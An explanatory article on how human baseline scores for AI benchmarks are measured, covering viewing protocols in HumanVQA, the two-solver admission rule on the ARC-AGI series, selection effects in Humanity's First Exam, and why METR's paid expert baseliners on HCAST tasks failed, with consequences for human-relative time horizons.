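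On MATH, a collection of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that the scale is based on very little data. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies that differed in sample size, incentives, time limits and access to tools. The categories are also broad. "Skilled generalist" covers both people with a bachelor's degree who passed a qualification exam and PhD scientists working outside their field.

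More seriously, the groups mostly took different tests. The analysis in the table leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including common-sense tests that people find easy but AI models have historically found hard. When the researchers included these, average humans ranked above domain experts. Average humans had mostly taken the common-sense tests, while skilled generalists had almost exclusively taken difficult science tests. As with the biophysicists and web developers, the groups had too few tasks in common. When the researchers filled some of the gaps with extrapolated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than they should have. The scale illustrates how much the chosen level of expertise matters, but the individual numbers are rough.

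### The same people under four viewing conditions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the people the same and changed the conditions, unlike all the comparisons above, in which the people differed. It studied visual question answering, in which a person or an AI model answers a question about an image. It took 960 questions, 96 from each of ten benchmarks, and reduced each one to a choice between two answers.

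The experiment varied how long participants saw the image and when they read the question, giving four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, enough for a general impression but generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the image or only after it. A brief flash of visual noise followed every image.

The study had 153 participants, who completed 35,136 trials. In the main part, 100 people recruited online answered 240 questions each, and 20 more did the same in a laboratory. Every participant worked under all four conditions, with different questions in each, so differences in ability between people cannot explain the results. The researchers also rotated the questions so that each one appeared in every condition. The online participants were US residents fluent in English. The researchers paid them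 $14 an hour and screened them with attention checks.

The table gives the online participants' accuracy, and the number of AI models out of 20 that scored higher.

| Condition | Image | Question | Human accuracy | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | no time limit | after the image | 75.8% | 7 |
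| Guided search | no time limit | before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

Accuracy differed by 14.0 percentage points between the hardest and easiest conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.5 to 15.6. The gap ranged from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a caption fits an image, to 24.4 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. Because each question had only two answers, someone who knew nothing would be right half the time. Under the same guessing assumption as for GPQA, people knew about 34% of the answers after a glimpse and 62% under guided search.

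Viewing time affected accuracy more than reading the question first did. When the question came after the image, unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time, but only 1.8 when they had a glimpse. Accuracy was only 2.7 points higher for the largest images than for the smallest, and the length of the visual noise had no measurable effect.

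The success rate on a single question could change much more than the average. On one question from Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, all five people were right under guided search, but only one of six was right after a glimpse. Kang and colleagues also show a question that was easier after a glimpse. With so few people per question, these differences may be partly luck, but they suggest that changing the protocol can change the order of tasks by difficulty as well as shift all their success rates.

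Seven of the 20 models did better than people who had only a glimpse and worse than people under guided search. Whether these models beat humans therefore depends on the protocol, which benchmark reports almost never describe in enough detail to tell. About half of the 101 reports that the researchers checked had no human score at all. The same adults scored 67% or 81% on the same questions depending on the protocol, so defining a success rate requires naming the protocol as well as the people.

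The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since nobody who wanted a fair human score would show people each image for only 80 milliseconds. The two conditions with unlimited time are more realistic, and they differ by only 5.2 points and one model. But a more ordinary choice, the number of answer options, also had a large effect. Another 33 participants answered 192 of the questions with their original two to five options instead of two. Their accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower across the four conditions, including 57.8% under guided search, compared with 73.6% with two options. The advantage of guided search over a glimpse stayed about the same, at 16.7 points with the original options and 14.4 with two.

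Scores from the benchmarks' creators differed even more. For V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while participants in guided search scored 60.6%. The comparison is approximate because the published score covers the full benchmark, but the participants had only two options, which should have made their task easier. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen without zooming. If so, the people who produced the published score may have had a better view. On Winoground, however, the published score of 89.5% was within two points of the guided search result.

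### Permitted aids

Each of the ten novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated between tasks with ordinary web access alone and tasks with access to several AI models as well. The AI models raised their accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. At least on this test, changing the permitted aids thus made more difference than years of training in virology. On a molecular biology test, the novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

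The effect disappeared on a long virology design task. This task used a different group of novices, who had science and programming backgrounds and were all given the key research paper. They scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think the AI models had less to add because the novices only had to read the right literature, not find it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is less reliable than the others.

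An aid may have little visible effect when almost everyone fails the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to AI models did not improve novices' completion of a set sequence of biology tasks. Few people in either group completed the sequence, so the trial provided little information about the difference between the groups. The AI models did help with one of the tasks, growing cells, by reducing the time and number of tries people needed.

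### Expertise and the rated difficulty of puzzles

Most of the evidence so far concerns how high success rates are. A small study of nonograms bears indirectly on a separate question, whether experts and beginners agree on which tasks are harder. A nonogram is a logic puzzle in which numbers beside each row and column show which squares of a grid to fill in. In *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) had 67 students each attempt three puzzles from a set of six and rate their difficulty from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with the work a computer program needed to solve the same puzzles. One measure of this work was the number of conflicts, or times the program ran into a contradiction.

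Overall, the computed measures did not predict which puzzles people found harder. The rank correlation between conflicts and rated difficulty was zero. But the relationship depended on expertise, which the researchers measured by combining six answers about each student's skill and experience into a score. They estimated that ten extra conflicts raised the difficulty rating by about 0.3 points for a student one unit below the average score, and lowered it by about 0.2 points for a student one unit above. He and colleagues describe this as experts' ratings becoming less sensitive to the computed difficulty. Taken at face value, however, the estimates imply that the most expert students found the high-conflict puzzles slightly easier.

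This result concerns ratings, not success. Experts might rate a puzzle as harder than beginners do and still complete it more often, and in this study the more expert students solved the puzzles faster, made fewer errors and asked for fewer hints. Because the study used only six puzzles, it is at most weak evidence that the order of task difficulty can differ between experts and beginners, as Birnbaum's model allows.

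### Thin evidence on tool familiarity

There is much less direct evidence on tool familiarity than on expertise. GPQA's outsiders lacked knowledge of a whole field. The Virology Capabilities Test paired people with methods they knew, but they also knew the surrounding field, and the test had no comparison group of equally expert virologists who had never used the method. He and colleagues asked people separately about their skill at nonograms and at puzzles in general, which is close to the distinction between tool familiarity and expertise. The two answers tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers merged them into one score.

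The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists one human score from people explicitly described as unfamiliar with the tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software, computer science students who did not know the software completed 72.4% of the tasks. The list has no score from people who did know it, so the students' result does not show how much familiarity would have helped. METR's comparison of maintainers with outside contractors is closer to a controlled test, but the contractors mainly lacked context rather than familiarity with the tools, and METR measured how long the tasks took rather than how often people succeeded.

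In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could recruit programmers of similar expertise who had never used CUDA, train a random half of them in it, and give everyone the same kernel-writing tasks. If the success rates were 80% and 10%, as in the invented example, ten people in each group would very probably be enough to detect the difference on a single task. Detecting a difference between 60% and 45% would require about 170 in each group.

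Testing the same people before and after training would need fewer participants. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, used a similar design to test the effect of background knowledge. Experts answered questions in their own subfields, received background information the researchers had prepared, and answered the same questions again. With this design, people may improve on the second try simply because they have had longer to think. For CUDA, researchers could avoid this problem by using different tasks before and after training and swapping the two sets for half the participants.

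## Benchmarks that keep a task only if enough people solve it

Many benchmark builders give each candidate task to several people and keep it only if enough of them succeed. This is simpler than the method Rein and his colleagues used for GPQA Diamond, where they chose questions partly by who had answered them correctly. Keeping only the tasks that enough people solve removes those that contain mistakes or that nobody could do, and it lets the builders state that people can do everything in the benchmark. But the benchmark's definition then depends on whom they recruited, because a different group might have solved different tasks.

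In the CUDA kernel example, the invented success rates were 80% for programmers who know CUDA and 10% for those who don't. A benchmark builder might have ten people try each candidate task and keep the tasks that at least two of them solve. The CUDA task would almost certainly be kept if all ten knew CUDA, but would have only about a 26% chance if none did. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same rule to the same candidates and publish different benchmarks because they recruited different people.

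### Online workers on ARC-AGI-1

The best-known benchmarks that select tasks this way belong to the ARC series, which began in 2019 with François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The person has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires no specialist knowledge. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*).

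A much larger study of the public tasks produced lower scores. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They paid each person $10, plus $1 for solving one randomly chosen task and describing the solution adequately. Most people received five random tasks from either the training set or the harder evaluation set, which have 400 tasks each. Participants had up to three submissions per task and no time limit on any single task. Each task went to ten to twelve people on average.

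The average success rate was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. On first submissions alone, the rates were 59.9% and 47.8%. Yet 790 of the 800 tasks, or 98.8%, had at least one solver. This share is higher than the average success rates because only one person in a group has to solve the task. If a task has a success rate of 30%, there is a 97% chance that at least one person in a group of ten will solve it.

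LeGris and colleagues call the average a measure of performance, and the share of tasks that somebody solved a measure of competence. They expect performance to change with pay, time pressure and the people sampled, and regard competence as the more durable measure. But the share solved by somebody depends on how many people try each task. LeGris and colleagues expect that a thousand people per task would solve more of the tasks than ten did, whereas testing more people of the same kind would not systematically raise the average.

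The average also depends on how researchers treat people who quit. About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing. The estimated success rate would be 55.9% if they had failed every remaining task and 68.9% if they had solved every one.

### The two-solver rule on ARC-AGI-2

LeGris and colleagues tested tasks already in the benchmark, whereas Chollet and colleagues used human results to decide which tasks to include in its successor, ARC-AGI-2. They tested 407 people from a range of occupations, mostly in San Diego, in 90-minute sessions. They paid each person $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 per task solved. A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within their first two submissions. About two thirds of the candidate tasks had a single test grid.

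People solved 62% of the candidate test grids they attempted. On the tasks that passed selection, they solved 66% of the grids, or 75% when averaged task by task. Chollet and colleagues then treated each task's success rate as its difficulty and divided the evaluation tasks into three sets whose average success rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

Rein doubted this kind of measure, but his objection may matter less for these puzzles than for software tasks, because Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results and their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. People still differed considerably in speed and accuracy, and everyone in the sample had chosen to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles for money.

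### How hard tasks pass the rule

If a proportion p of people can solve a task and n people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The middle term is the chance that nobody succeeds, and the last is the chance that exactly one person does. The table gives the results for three tasks.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with 2 testers | With 5 testers | With 10 testers |
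|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 1% | 10% | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 81% | 99% |
| 4 in 5 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The rule becomes more lenient as more people try a task. With two testers, it excludes many tasks that most people can do, while with ten it admits nearly a third of tasks that eight people in nine cannot do. Between 2 and 10 people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* gives an average of about 9 or 10, so the rule was lenient for most tasks.

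Suppose a builder writes 100 tasks that 80% of people can solve and 100 that one person in nine can solve, and keeps a task if at least two testers solve it. With ten testers per task, all of the easier tasks and about 31 of the harder ones would pass, and the average person would solve 64% of the resulting benchmark. If the builder changed only the number of testers, to two per task, about 64 easier tasks and one harder one would pass, and the average person would solve 79%.

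Critics on internet forums have argued that chance admissions of this kind lowered the human average on ARC-AGI-2. One critic pointed out that more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers, so the designers had evidently written many tasks that were very hard for people. If each of those 300 had ten testers and a true success rate of one in nine, about 130 other tasks just as hard would have passed by luck. The real number is probably smaller, since some of the rejected candidates may have been impossible.

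The same critic estimated from a published chart that the average person solved at most 53% of the semi-private set, which ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses to score commercial AI models. The overall averages of 66% and 75% are higher partly because Chollet and colleagues put tasks that most people solved easily into the training set. ARC Prize (2025) said at launch that ARC-AGI-2 had "the same relative ease for humans" as ARC-AGI-1. Online workers with two submissions averaged 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that ARC-AGI-2 is somewhat harder, although the people and the pay were different.

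One reply is that participants had at most 90 minutes and might have solved more with longer. The pay may also have discouraged persistence, because someone who gets $5 per solved task earns more by leaving a hard one and trying the next. If so, the average is low because of the protocol as well as the tasks. Giving the admitted tasks to new people, with more time and no reward for skipping, would help show how much each contributes. Neither explanation undermines the narrower claim that at least two people solved every task.

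### Members of the public on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with simple video games, called environments, that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and how to win, then complete every level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments in San Francisco. They were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they completed. Each person had one attempt per environment, though they could restart the current level. The organisers asked people to end each attempt after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30.

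The foundation considered an environment for the benchmark only if at least two of about ten people completed all its levels. It sent failed environments back to their developers for revision and another chance to pass. If one person in nine could complete an environment both before and after revision, it would have a 31% chance of passing a single round with ten testers and a 52% chance of passing at least one of two rounds with ten new testers each.

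ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public environments. People completed them in 145 of 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried the environment r11l completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. A random ten of those 14 people would include both successful players only about half the time. The success rate on the private environments is probably lower, since ARC Prize deliberately made the public ones easier.

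Two decisions about which attempts to count probably raised these rates. A session counted as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost at once did not count as failures. The foundation also excluded some participants who had rushed through many environments and abandoned the harder ones, apparently because they misunderstood the pay. Among the attempts that counted, the median unsuccessful one lasted 5.9 minutes of the 20 allowed, which suggests that many people gave up before they ran out of time.

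The table compares the three studies.

| Tasks | People | Pay | Submissions or attempts allowed | Average success rate | Tasks that enough people solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation set | Online workers | $10, with a possible $1 bonus | 3 submissions | 64% | 98.8%, by at least one person |
| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | Public, mostly in San Diego | $115–150, plus $5 per task | First 2 submissions counted for selection | 66% of test grids | 100%, by at least two people |
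| ARC-AGI-3, public set | Public in San Francisco | $115–140, plus $5 per environment | 1 attempt | 42% | 100%, by at least two people |

The 100% figures for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 result from the admission rule, which excludes any task that too few people solved. The figures would be 100% whatever the average person could do.

When ARC-AGI-3 was new, the foundation contrasted this 100% with scores below 1% for the best AI models. A forum user, momom2, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that guaranteed a high human score, and roughly estimated the average human score at 40–80%. The objection is fair, because a group of people got credit if any two of them succeeded, while each AI model had to succeed alone. Even so, the AI models were far behind the average person at the time. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and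 colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have since largely solved the public environments with the help of harnesses, programs that manage a model's memory and planning.

Liu and colleagues also tested people on the public environments, but they selected people and attempts rather than tasks. They recruited players online, admitted only those who completed a practice game within ten minutes, and analysed only completed games. All 144 recorded games from their 64 players are therefore successes. This suited their study of how people work out unfamiliar rules, but the games cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

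### Measuring people with the answers that selected the tasks

Admitting hard tasks by luck lowers the average person's true success rate on a benchmark, but calculating the human score from the same answers that selected the tasks raises the published figure. If there are two testers and both must solve a task for it to be admitted, the measured success rate on every admitted task is 100%. With ten testers and the same two-solver rule, a task that 11% of people can solve passes only when the testers do better than expected, so its measured success rate averages 24% when it passes.

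*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show the size of this effect. The benchmark consists of elementary questions that people should find easy but AI models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions without calculators, web search or AI, and none of them had written or reviewed the questions they answered. Their accuracy was 80.3%. Kelly and colleagues kept the 251 questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly, then removed 115 of these after checking for ambiguities and other faults. The same people's accuracy on the remaining 136 questions was 90.8%.

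The entire increase came from selecting questions based on human answers. All four people answered 159 of the 251 questions correctly, and three of the four answered the other 92 correctly, so human accuracy was 90.8% before the later check. That check removed almost half of these questions, and accuracy stayed the same. On the 64 questions that failed the human test, accuracy was 39%.

Part of the increase is real, because the rejected questions were harder on average, and the rest is luck. If every candidate question had a true success rate of 80.3%, about 18% of them would still have failed the test by chance. Measured accuracy on the remaining questions would have been 88%, although new people would still have answered only 80.3% correctly. The actual results vary more than chance alone would produce, so the questions did differ in difficulty. If their true success rates follow a beta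 distribution, a standard curve for proportions, fitting it to the results suggests that new people would answer about 85% of the final questions correctly.

The strongest AI models outscore people whether the human figure is 85% or 90.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answers 97.8% of the benchmark correctly on a single try. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 87.1%, scores below the published human figure of 90.8% and slightly above the corrected figure of 85%. These comparisons are approximate because the AI models also answered three variants of each question that Kelly and colleagues did not give to people.

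The selection also favoured people over AI models. A question became a candidate only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong, and it stayed in only if most of the four people got it right. Across 19 categories, human and AI accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for AI models. People did worst on logical deduction, which AI models almost always got right, so those questions were less likely to pass either test. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected for the models' blind spots, and most of the models they evaluated came out after they had finished writing the questions.

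METR applied a similar filter to its shortest tasks, which take from one second to about thirty. In one of them, the person must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 such tasks and removed those that more than one baseliner failed, which left 66. The baseliners were METR employees with relevant expertise. Four attempted each multiple-choice task, and three attempted each fill-in-the-blank task, where they could keep answering until they were right or chose to skip.

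Adding testers makes a limit on failures stricter and a requirement for two successes more lenient. If 80% of people can do a task, the chance of at most one failure is 82% with four testers but only 38% with ten. Under METR's rule, a task that half of people can do would pass 31% of the time with four testers and 50% with three, so the standard was looser for the fill-in tasks.

The filter removed only five tasks, so it probably had little effect on METR's time horizons. But it limits what the human results can show about difficulty. Of the 249 attempts that Kwa and colleagues used, 236 (95%) succeeded. That success rate is for METR employees on tasks that METR employees had rarely failed, and programmers elsewhere might succeed less often.

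## Paid expert attempts at software tasks and why they failed

METR's employees rarely failed its shortest tasks, but the outside professionals it paid to attempt longer ones failed 38% to 49% of the time, depending on which attempts are counted. These attempts are some of the best evidence on how often experts complete software tasks that can take hours, although METR collected them to measure how long the tasks take rather than how often people succeed.

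### Recruitment, pay and recordings

Kwa and colleagues took the longer tasks in their paper from two collections. Ninety-seven are from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). These are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each.

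Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that METR found its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts. 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each. Rein said in the AXRP interview that METR assigned tasks by hand, trying to give people ones on which they had a lot of relevant expertise.

The baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it excluded attempts with problems such as forbidden use of AI tools. Kwa and colleagues also watched 50 recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. If the nine-minute oxDNA task was typical, that took about two to seven minutes.

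Witkin reports that the baseliners earned $50 to $100 per hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. On a task that averaged four hours, someone on $80 per hour would earn a $160 bonus for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest.

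Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly, since only one person per task could win the speed bonus. This is a fair worry if a baseliner had no other task to move on to, but if one was available, an hour on it would have earned the same base pay and a new chance at a bonus.

He also objects to calling the results times for "humans" because they come from about three successful attempts per task, all by people from one professional network. This objection applies equally to success rates.

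### The reference human

According to Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author of the paper, METR's human times are supposed to represent a new hire, contractor or consultant who has never seen the particular task, codebase or research question. This person has all the relevant background knowledge and already knows the main tools, frameworks and techniques. For the oxDNA task, this would be a biophysicist who runs oxDNA regularly but has never seen these input files.

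Barnes hoped this choice would help predict how AI models perform. The models have probably memorised most of the background knowledge but have not trained on most individual tasks or projects. Her definition is much more specific than "a human expert", but it doesn't specify how skilled the person is. METR (2026) concedes in a note on the limits of time horizons that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its baseliners.

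The baseliners did not always match the definition. In the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic. When contractors attempted repair jobs from METR's own code, they often didn't know the tools and techniques involved. One question was "what is DVC?", a program for managing data and the steps that process it. Someone who has to ask this lacks the tool familiarity of Barnes's reference human, so their failure does not show that the reference human would fail.

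### Two counts of the attempts

Kwa and colleagues give two totals for the number of attempts. In the main text, they count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, of which 286 succeeded, or 51%. In an appendix, they count 286 successes from about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, or 62%. (The 563 attempts that Witkin mentions cover all of HCAST, including tasks that the paper does not use.)

Both counts have the same number of successes, so RE-Bench seems to add about 98 attempts and no successes. This is probably because RE-Bench had no pass mark when people attempted it. METR told them to get the best score they could in eight hours, and later set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. About half of such people would reach a mark set this way on almost any task, easy or hard, so a success rate for RE-Bench would be a poor measure of difficulty.

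The better estimate for HCAST is therefore 62%. Even this may be slightly low, because the 460 attempts may include some that METR rejected for cheating or other problems. If there were 30 of these, the rate would be 67%.

A success rate for the whole collection also hides large differences between tasks. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on its researchers' estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a contributed task that no baseliner completed, so its recorded success rate would be 0%. Yet METR had confirmed that every task was possible by having someone complete it at least once, often a member of its own staff or someone working under looser conditions.

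### The causes of failure

Kwa and colleagues attribute "a substantial fraction" of the failures to causes that would not affect an AI model, but they do not give a number. METR similarly explains in its note on limitations that it leaves failures out of its time estimates because baseliners "often failed for non-relevant reasons". Such causes may still be relevant to a human success rate.

Some people failed because METR had misjudged their expertise. If METR had mistakenly assigned the oxDNA task to a web developer, that person would be outside the reference population, and their failure should not lower the task's success rate. But reviewers cannot safely make this judgement once they know the result. If they attributed every failure to a lack of expertise, every task that anyone completed would have a success rate of 100%.

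Other people who failed had the right general background but had never used a tool that the task depended on. Rein accepts that such a failure still provides some information. It shows that a good programmer who doesn't know the tool may fail the task, which matters to an employer who hires generalists. But it provides almost no information about Barnes's reference human, who does know the tool. It is also a poor guide to how AI models will perform. On METR's own code, the models knew the tools that contractors had to ask about but struggled with the larger context of the codebase.

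Infrastructure faults, such as a crashed machine, can make long tasks look harder than they are, because a longer attempt leaves more time for something to break. If a fatal fault occurred in 2% of working hours, such faults would ruin 2% of one-hour attempts and 15% of eight-hour attempts.

Failures caused by boredom are harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their capabilities, possibly because they were bored or had been interrupted. More people will quit a tedious task out of boredom than an interesting one, so these failures do reflect something about the task. But an employee whose manager was waiting for the result would probably have carried on.

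The pay scheme gave people a financial reason to quit tasks. Suppose someone paid $80 per hour has a 60% chance of finishing a task with another six hours of work, and the bonus for success is $160, so their expected bonus is $96. If they spend the six hours on three easier tasks instead, each with an 80% chance of success and an $80 bonus, their expected bonuses total $192. Their basic pay is the same either way, so they can expect to earn more by leaving. METR would then record a failure by someone who was more likely than not to succeed. Quitting is some evidence that a task was hard, since people had most reason to leave the tasks they found hardest, but counting it as a failure exaggerates the difficulty.

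Running out of time is much better evidence of difficulty. The HCAST contributor points out that METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours, and imagines two tasks. Completion times are spread evenly from 1 to 10 hours on one task and from 1 to 100 hours on the other. The people who finish within eight hours would average 4.5 hours on both tasks, but 78% of people would finish the shorter task in time and only 7% the longer one. Someone who looked only at the successful attempts would think the tasks were equally hard.

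In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts as evidence of task difficulty raises AI models' time horizons by 28–47% but changes the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%.

Nobody can calculate a corrected success rate for HCAST without knowing how many attempts failed for each reason. About 174 of the 460 attempts failed. Excluding failures unrelated to the task would raise the success rate from 62% to 77% if they made up half of all failures, or to 87% if they made up three quarters.

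### The baseliners' own time horizon

An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues calculated the same measure for their human baseliners and got about 1.5 hours. They had reason to expect about eight hours, because METR paid people to spend up to that long on a task.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that is less affected by a few very long times. Suppose a task takes the median person eight hours, and everyone works until they finish or reach an eight-hour limit. Half of them succeed, all in less than eight hours. If about two thirds of people would take between four and 16 hours without the limit, the geometric mean of the successful times is only about 4.6 hours. METR's measure would then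 give a 4.6-hour task with a 50% success rate, even though nobody gave up early.

A spread of that size is realistic. In its note on limitations, METR estimates that an ordinary average of the successful times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean, which implies that times vary by roughly a factor of two. The rest of the gap, from 4.6 hours down to 1.5, probably comes from people who stopped early, lacked the right knowledge or failed for the other reasons above.

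A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, gives the fitted curve for the baseliners. If d is the length of a task in minutes, their chance of success is approximately

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.55 − 0.385 log₂ d))).

This gives success rates of 93% for a one-minute task, 57% for one hour, 38% for four hours, 29% for eight hours and 22% for sixteen hours. The curve crosses 50% at 98 minutes, close to the 1.5 hours that Kwa and colleagues report. It also fits their remark that people often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks.

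Kwa and colleagues consider 1.5 hours artificially low as the human level because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, which METR had designed to obtain completion times from successful attempts. Ordinary experience supports this view, since most employers would worry about an engineer who completed only 57% of one-hour jobs, and people at work mostly take on tasks that they and their employer expect them to complete. The paper also gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so accepting the 1.5-hour figure would mean that o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in early 2025.

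A better measurement would be expensive. One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, put the cost of baselining at over $150,000. At a similar cost per attempt, fifty attempts at each of the 97 HCAST tasks would cost well over a million dollars.

### Comparing AI models with the baseliners

METR sets the baseliners' success rate aside, but including it makes a large difference to estimates of when AI models will match people. METR's usual measure requires an AI model to succeed 50% of the time at every task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this is not a human standard, because the baseliners succeeded only 22% of the time on 16-hour tasks. The post instead compares each model's success rate with the baseliners' rate at the same task length.

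It defines a model's human-relative horizon as the longest task length up to which the model is more reliable than the baseliners. Suppose the curve for an AI model has a and b in place of 2.55 and 0.385. The model and the baseliners are equally reliable when

log₂ d = (a − 2.55) / (b − 0.385).

For GPT-5, a is about 4.1 and b is about 0.58. With the unrounded values, the curves cross at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. There, GPT-5 and the baseliners both succeed about 36% of the time.

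The models' human-relative horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for their 50% horizons over the same period. If both trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

The post predicts that the human-relative horizon will grow even faster than this. If a model starts ahead of the baseliners and its success rate falls no more steeply with task length than theirs, it stays ahead at every length and its horizon is infinite. The post therefore also fits a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Because METR considers the baseliners' success rate too low, the post repeats the projection with higher rates on 16-hour tasks. These versions keep the chance of success on one-minute tasks at 93% and change only how steeply it falls with task length. The middle columns below follow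 from the same formula.

| Assumed human success rate at 16 hours | Implied rate at 1 hour | Implied rate at 4 hours | Projected date when AI models exceed people at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (fitted to the baseliners) | 57% | 38% | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 74% | 63% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 86% | 83% | 16 April 2027 |

Raising the assumed rate from 22% to 80% delays the projected date by only about seven and a half months, because the hyperbolic curve is steep by then. Estimates for individual models are far more sensitive to the rate. An addendum to the post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. If people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, that figure drops to 35.9 minutes. The same change lowers GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 440 minutes to 39.4, which puts it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5.

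The figure is enormous because the calculation divides by the difference between two values of b, about 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the baseliners, which is only 0.02. Doubling that difference would cut the horizon from over 800,000 years to about 15 months. The post warns against taking the 444 billion minutes literally and concludes that accurate projections need better human baselines.

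One commenter suspected that unexpectedly poor performance on some shorter tasks better explained Claude's result. This points to a weakness in the measure, because a model that gets worse at short tasks and no better at long ones has a flatter curve, which can give it a longer human-relative horizon. Claude's value of a was slightly worse than those of earlier models.

The commenter also listed the steepness of the curves for successive OpenAI models and saw no consistent trend towards the human value. The post's author replied that there was a statistically significant trend among OpenAI's models after GPT-3 (p ≈ 0.04), but agreed that it was noisy. Across all companies, the trend became significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. A statistical comparison strongly favoured a hyperbolic curve over an exponential one, but it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author acknowledges that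 the result depends heavily on which models are included.

Another problem is the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI models with each doubling in length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rises at a nearly steady rate outside that range. A single slope for the whole range is therefore probably too shallow for long tasks, which would make the human-relative horizon too long. METR also corrected a regularisation mistake in its measurements in March 2026, after publishing the Claude result that the addendum uses. Regularisation affects the fitted slopes, so a correction could greatly change a horizon that depends on a difference of 0.02.

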